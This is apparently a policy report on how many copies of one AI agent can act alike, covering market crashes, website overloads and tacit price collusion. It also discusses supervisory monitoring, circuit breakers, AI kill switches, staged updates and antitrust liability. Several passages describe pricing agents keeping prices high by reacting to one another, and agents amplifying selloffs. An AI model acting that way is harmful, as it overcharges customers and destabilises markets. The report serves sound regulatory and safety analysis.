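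Call the total for one day S. If N clients trade independently, S² is N on average. If they all trade together, it is N². The effective number of deciders is therefore

N² / average of S²

For 400 clients with a correlation of 0.05, the average of S² is 8,380, which gives about 19 effective deciders. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 would raise the published average by 50², or 2,500, which the supervisor can subtract.

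Adding noise to protect privacy reduces accuracy only a little when there are many clients, because a shared movement grows in proportion to their number while the noise that protects one client does not. In Kohli's simulations of 1,260 trading days, noise under the strictest privacy setting changed the estimate by 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with 10 million. The noise had more effect on an alarm based on the noisy total. Under the same setting, it set off the alarm on an additional 23% of days with 100,000 clients, but on no additional days with a million.

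The supervisor should receive the size of the copies' total trades as well as the effective number of deciders. In Kohli's 240 simulated markets, the correlation between agents' trades explained only 1% of the variation in later severe falls, while the size of the swings in their total explained 35%. Copies can be very alike and still trade too little to matter. The rescaling in the first step hides this because it gives small and large savers the same weight, so Kohli has the firms send their total trades in money through the same channel. Kohli's fragility index predicted the later falls with an average error of 0.39 percentage points. The typical fall was 0.87%, so the index is useful for a rough warning but is not precise.

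The proposal has so far been tested only in simulation. It assumes that firms follow the procedure correctly and don't secretly work with whoever adds up the totals. Firms would also have to know which trades came from AI agents, and a supervisor who wanted to blame a particular model would need a separate total for each one.

### What authorities collect and test

Financial authorities are paying attention to copies that act alike, but they still do most of their regular monitoring through surveys. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on who used AI, but only a few collected any on whether AI made market participants act alike. Fewer than half gathered monitoring data every year, and none did so more often, though most planned to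 expand their monitoring.

The board found no one using direct indicators of AI-driven market correlation, such as a measure of how AI models interact or the results of stress tests. The substitutes it suggested include how many institutions use each widely used model and how much autonomy they give it. Even the number of institutions is hard to count, because some firms report a model they have bought and modified as a third party's, while others report it as their own. The count would help estimate how far one provider's fault could spread, but Kohli's results suggest it would be of little use in estimating the risk of a market-wide fall.

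The Bank of England has gone furthest in public towards testing the problem directly. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said its tests would focus on herding that could make selloffs worse. In June, Breeden warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in stressed markets. She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but this could change quickly.

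The herding tests Breeden described are part of the Bank of England's joint project with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced the project on 4 June. The partners are building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. They will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow written rules, to learn what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. The announcement contains no findings, and the Bank of England was still working on the project in November. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector.

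In its November assessment, the Bank recognised that agents could cause trouble together even when each one works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank judged that use of such agents in the most important financial functions was still limited. A survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, gives some idea of how much freedom firms allow their agents.

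| What the agents may do | Share of responding firms that use such agents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures show how many firms could be exposed, but not whether their agents would act alike. To find that out, a survey would have to ask firms which models and risk limits they use. Data on what the agents do would be better.

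Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Simulations by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, suggest that authorities also need to know what kind of agent they are watching. Q-learning programs coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied more and was harder to predict.

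International guidance has so far concentrated on individual firms. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) summarises 12 practices for using AI responsibly that the Board proposed in June 2026. They cover matters such as board oversight, model selection, data, human supervision and cybersecurity. A firm could do well on all of these and still run an agent that sells at the same time as other firms' agents.

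### Usage analysis and agent identifiers

Anthropic introduced its Clio system in 2024 to learn what people use its models for and to find misuse. A language model sorts conversations into groups, and staff see a summary of each group instead of the conversations themselves. To detect unplanned coordination, a developer would need to count how many copies try to do the same thing to the same target in the same minute. A developer with access to its agents' requests could do this without reading the rest of the conversations, but it would still need the target, such as a shop or exchange, to report what happened next.

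If agents had identifiers, the shop or exchange could do part of this work itself. In 2024, Alan Chan and co-authors proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it. If that information included the model and version, an exchange could calculate V separately for each model and compare the results. According to Business Quarter's report on the Bank of England's November assessment, financial institutions will also have to establish which system started a transaction and on whose behalf.

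Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can very easily copy an agent or change it slightly, and that there is no accepted standard for when the result becomes a new agent. A developer facing penalties could therefore release a barely altered version under a new name. Recording each agent's base model, version and deploying company would help analysts group the agents in several ways.

These identifiers should also stay out of the copies' prompts. A model or version number that every copy can read would be another shared input, like the agent_id in the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, and could cause the coordination it was meant to help detect. Ordinary code can attach the identifier to each request after the copy has made its choice.

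## Responding to an effect nobody intended, and who answers for it

After an alarm, someone can slow down the shared environment, change the copies, or change what the copies share. Any of these measures can itself make the copies act together if it reaches them all at once. Once the emergency is over, it may be unclear who should answer for the damage, since competition law mostly punishes agreements and the copies have made none.

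| Response | Who can do it | How fast | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt all trading | An exchange, under rules set in advance | Seconds | Traders may rush to sell first |
| Limit requests | A shop or platform | Minutes | Rejected copies may all try again together |
| Shut out certain agents | A platform, bank or exchange that can identify them | Minutes | Users lose a service, and a market may lose buyers |
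| Return to an earlier model | The developer, or a deployer that can choose its version | Minutes to hours | Every copy changes its behaviour at once |
| Release a fix in stages | The developer | Days | Most copies keep the fault in the meantime |
| Change a shared input | Whoever supplies it | Minutes for a prompt, years for some equipment | The new input may be shared too |

A limit on how many requests each user can send does nothing if 400 copies send one request each. The service has to limit the total and control when rejected copies retry. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and normally gets 60. It fails, and when it reopens, 1,000 copies are waiting to try again. If they all retry in the first minute, the service fails again. With 40 requests a minute to spare, it needs at least 25 minutes to clear the backlog. If each copy waits a random time of up to 40 minutes,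 the load averages 85 requests a minute.

### Selling before the halt

Stock exchanges have used market-wide halts, also called circuit breakers, since the 1987 crash. In the US, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. At 20%, trading stops until the next day. The pause gives investors time to check the news and place orders to buy. The 7% halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

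But traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it, which economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described it in a 1994 theoretical paper. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a later paper by Chen, Petukhov and co-authors, presents a model in which prices become more volatile as they approach the limit and are more likely to reach it. Investors who have borrowed money reduce their holdings early because they will not be able to sell during the halt.

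Evidence from real markets suggests that traders may rush to sell when they expect a halt. On 27 October 1997, New York stopped trading for half an hour after the Dow had fallen 350 points. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in less than half an hour, which closed the market for the day. Goldstein and Kavajecz found signs that traders had hurried to trade before the market reached the limit. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and a full closure at 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the system. The limits were so close together that investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, but bad economic news that week may also have contributed to the falls.

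Copies could strengthen the magnet effect because they would all decide to sell early at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 copies would otherwise sell evenly as a market's fall deepened from 5% to 10%, or 200 copies per percentage point. If a halt at 7% leads them all to sell before it, they sell between 5% and 7%, or 500 copies per percentage point. A tester can check for this by simulating a market with a halt and comparing runs where the agents' prompts mention the halt rule with runs where they don't. The five-second pause in 2010 probably avoided the problem because nobody had time to sell ahead of it.

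### Kill switches for AI traders

A circuit breaker stops everyone from trading for a set time when the price reaches a set level, whereas a kill switch stops particular programs when someone decides they are doing harm. EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately. In June 2026, Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This was a question for the Bank of England's simulation work to explore, not a plan. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September.

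A switch meant for faulty models might not be triggered when copies cause a crash by working as designed, a danger that the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) acknowledges. The trigger would therefore have to depend on market activity, such as the size of the copies' combined orders, rather than on evidence of a fault.

Stopping the copies can also make a fall in share prices worse if they are buying more than they are selling. Suppose investors want to sell 100 million shares and buy 80 million, a gap of 20 million.

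| The copies' part of these orders | Left after the copies stop | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million sales, 32 million purchases | 50 million sales, 48 million purchases | 2 million |
| 30 million sales, 40 million purchases | 70 million sales, 40 million purchases | 30 million |

Whoever controls the switch therefore needs to know which way the copies are trading, and an exchange can't tell unless it can identify their orders.

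The Bank of England also runs a panel of experts from finance, technology and universities. Some members worried that using a kill switch on a system could stop payments across the financial system, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The panel also discussed whether agents might act too fast for people to use such controls in time. Some members favoured circuit breakers that firms define in advance for their riskiest systems.

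A platform can restrict agents without shutting them all down. Idowu and colleagues describe three levels of restriction: confining an agent to low-value dealings under closer watch, removing it for a fixed period, and banning it permanently. They warn that harsh penalties could also make agents avoid useful cooperation. The Bank of England noted in November that some banks have already restricted other companies' agents from accessing customers' accounts. This protects a bank against a sudden rush of withdrawals by agents, but its customers can no longer use those agents with their accounts.

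### Rolling back and staggering updates

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can usually switch every copy to an earlier version within minutes. With an open-weight model, each company that runs a copy has to make the change itself. Many other deployers depend on a supplier that can change the model without their involvement. Members of the Bank's panel said that such updates often arrive at short notice and could cause failures at many firms at once.

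Breeden pointed to a July 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could no longer receive a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand.

A roll-back can do harm even when the earlier version works well. Suppose copies manage $10 billion of savings, and the new model keeps 60% in shares while the old one keeps 50%. If the developer switches all the copies back at once, they will sell $1 billion of shares. If it switches a random twentieth of them on each of 20 trading days, they will sell about $50 million a day.

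Developers often release an update to a small group first, to catch faults before they reach everyone. This works for faults that show up in a single copy, but it can hide coordination. Suppose each of 1,000 deployments acts in 30% of time windows, independently of the others, and an update introduces a correlation of 0.05 among the copies that receive it.

| Deployments with the update | Standard deviation of the number acting |
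|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 103 |

With 50 updated copies, the total looks almost normal, and a developer who watched only for overloads would release the update to everyone. But within the group of 50, the variance is about 3.5 times what independent copies would produce, and a few dozen windows would usually be enough to detect that.

### Changing what the copies share

Changing a prompt or a data feed can be the fastest remedy, especially if tests have already shown which input links the copies. But an emergency warning is also a shared input. If a shop tells every copy that its website is overloaded and names an alternative, they may all move there. If the website needs to lose 30% of its traffic, each copy should instead move with a probability of 30%, using its own random draw.

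An authority can limit what competitors announce about their prices. Idowu and colleagues give the example of container shipping companies that publicly signalled future price increases. In 2016, the European Commission had them stop publishing non-binding plans, but did not fine them. Under this remedy, customers get less notice of price rises. It also covers only announcements, so copies of the agent could still react to the prices that sellers actually charge.

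### Why the law looks for an agreement

Suppose two hotels separately buy the same pricing agent. Each copy reads the other hotel's prices on a booking website and expects that hotel to match any price cut, so neither copy cuts prices. Guests pay more than they would under competition, which raises a legal difficulty.

1. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A court needs evidence that the firms reached a common understanding.
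2. EU law prohibits agreements and also "concerted practices", a looser form of cooperation. But the EU's Court of Justice allows each firm to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, as long as they have no contact that removes the uncertainty between them.
3. The hotels have had no contact and their agents have exchanged no messages. Each hotel has only an ordinary contract with a software supplier.
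4. High prices alone do not fill the gap. The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful.

The American legal scholar Donald Turner gave a reason for this gap in 1962, when he argued that a court could not sensibly order firms to set prices without considering how their rivals would respond. That objection is weaker for software, because a court can order a firm to remove a rival's price from an agent's data, whereas it can't make a manager forget that price. In the experiments with pricing agents, changes of this kind often lowered prices.

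The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms, since investigators can test a program but not a manager's mind. Keppo and colleagues similarly argue that high prices hurt customers, whatever process inside the agents produces them. The strongest objection to such a law comes from their own results, in which the same model kept prices high against a patient copy but charged less against an impatient one. A regulator therefore could not classify an agent as legal or illegal by testing it alone, and a firm might break the law because of what its competitor installed.

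They also suggest that authorities reviewing a merger should check whether it would give more sellers the same pricing objectives. This would reduce the risk in advance without requiring anyone to prove an agreement, but it would not affect firms that come to use similar agents without merging.

All these rules concern competition. If copies crash a shop's website or cause a market to fall, there may be no competition case, and the injured party would have to rely on contracts, negligence law or financial regulation.

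### When a common supplier becomes the hub

Prosecutors can sometimes find an agreement that runs through a shared supplier. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub, its customers as the spokes and an understanding among the customers as the rim. The best-known recent case is against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc.*, filed in August 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice and several states alleged that landlords were sharing confidential data through the software and using it to align their rents.

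RealPage's November 2025 settlement bars its software from using competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, with limited exceptions, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told the court. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing users' prices, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

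RealPage's antitrust settlement with the Justice Department includes a three-year monitorship (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025) but no financial penalty (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). A federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). LivCor, one of the landlords in the litigation, separately agreed to pay $7 million to nine states (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

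Opinions differ on how much the case changed. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, considers it "much ado about nothing" and expects landlords to carry on mostly as before. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defended the settlement as aimed precisely at the harm in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He said the problem was that competitors replaced independent decisions with shared confidential information, not the mathematics.

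When competitors use copies of the same AI agent, the hard part of a price-fixing case is showing that they agreed with one another. In December 2024, a Seattle court let a price-fixing case over the rental software Yardi go ahead. Courts dismissed the claims in two cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. Glad said such cases depend on an agreement of this kind, whether the competitors share a spreadsheet or a language model.

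In Glad's example, two competitors give the same model nonpublic data about their prices or capacity and then follow its recommendations. If each understood that its data would shape the advice its rival received, prosecutors might have a case. Glad added that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so a model could become a hub even if nobody built it to be one. But prosecutors would still have to show that the firms knew this and that the data affected the prices. Many business contracts also exclude such training.

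This theory does not cover the two hotels that use the same agent, because their copies read only public prices. The RealPage settlement also does not restrict the use of public prices.

### New laws and a duty to understand the tool

Two US states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The data need not be secret, so the definition could cover copies of an agent that read public prices. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another person into adopting its recommended price. The law also makes it easier for a case to survive an early motion to dismiss. If the two hotels had no understanding and faced no pressure from the supplier, they would probably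 still not be liable.

New York's 2025 law goes further but applies only to rental homes. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents using software that collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents. The law doesn't require proof that the landlords talked to one another. However, because it covers software that gathers competitors' information, it may not apply to copies of an agent that merely share a policy.

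Another approach is to expect firms to understand the agents they use. Since November 2024, the Antitrust Division's guidance on compliance programmes has covered whether a company assesses the risks of its AI and pricing software. Glad said that companies should know which pricing tools they use, what data go in and where the outputs go. Glad does not accept "the model did it" as an answer. Intent depends on what people knew when they decided to contribute to and rely on the system, regardless of who wrote the code.

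DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) called the speech the clearest preview yet of how the division would use criminal enforcement against algorithmic pricing. Software also leaves evidence that an informal cartel would not. Each query and change of settings may leave a record, and engineers can come forward as witnesses. In January 2026, the division paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about online car auctions.

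These expectations would help most when a firm has something to hide. A careful firm might test its agent, discover that copies keep prices high by reacting to each other, and continue to use it. The firm would know about the effect without having agreed to it with a competitor. The guidance would give prosecutors better records, but it would not make tacit collusion illegal. It could even discourage testing if firms feared the results would become evidence against them.

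### Whether the developer should answer

Suppose a shop's website can handle 200 requests a minute, and 400 copies of the agent each send one in the same minute. No single user's request caused the failure in the usual legal sense, because the website would have failed without it. The developer could have prevented the failure by giving each copy a random delay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should generally fall on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. Here that looks like the developer, which controls the policy, can test many copies together and can update them all.

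Idowu and colleagues give a related reason not to place all the blame on deployers. Penalties could be unfair to them when the behaviour emerged from many agents and they never programmed it. Deployers may also have little chance to prevent it, since suppliers often tell them little about how a model works or when it will change.

The strongest objection to holding the developer responsible is that it controls only part of what happens. It doesn't see the shop's capacity, other developers' agents or, in many cases, its customers' instructions. In several experiments, changing an instruction was enough to alter how pricing agents behaved. The case for responsibility is also weaker when several vendors' models behave alike, because no developer can then correct the combined effect by changing only its own model. A developer with 10% of the agents might prevent nothing even if it made its own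 copies perfectly independent.

It would be hard to hold the developer liable under existing law. An EU directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries, damaged property and lost data caused by defects, but not for purely financial losses such as an inflated hotel bill. A claimant would also have to show a defect, which is difficult if every copy did what its makers said it would.

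Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, places responsibility on the firm that uses the agent. Speaking personally, not for the Bank, he said that a manager who chooses a complex trading program over a simpler one is responsible for any problem that the difference between them causes. He also said that such programs should have internal limits and a human with a kill switch (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity.

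Hall's rule gives firms a good reason to test what they buy, and it is easy to apply when one firm's program goes wrong. It works less well when each firm has acted reasonably, because a hundred careful firms that can't see one another's positions may still all sell at once. Making each firm liable for its own losses would not make any of them pay for the extra fall in prices they caused together.

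Whoever can see the combined effect must therefore bear some of the responsibility. The Financial Policy Committee concluded that safeguards within firms would need to change as agents became more independent, and that authorities would have to check whether the safeguards for the whole system were adequate. The UK can designate important suppliers to the financial sector as critical third parties and supervise them, and the Treasury added five more on 17 November 2026. The committee said this regime would only partly address some risks from advanced AI.

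The committee also wants questions of liability and compensation settled quickly, which requires tracing each agent's actions. From 18 March 2027, UK financial firms will have to report more about the outside suppliers they depend on. These reports should show which firms rely on the same supplier.
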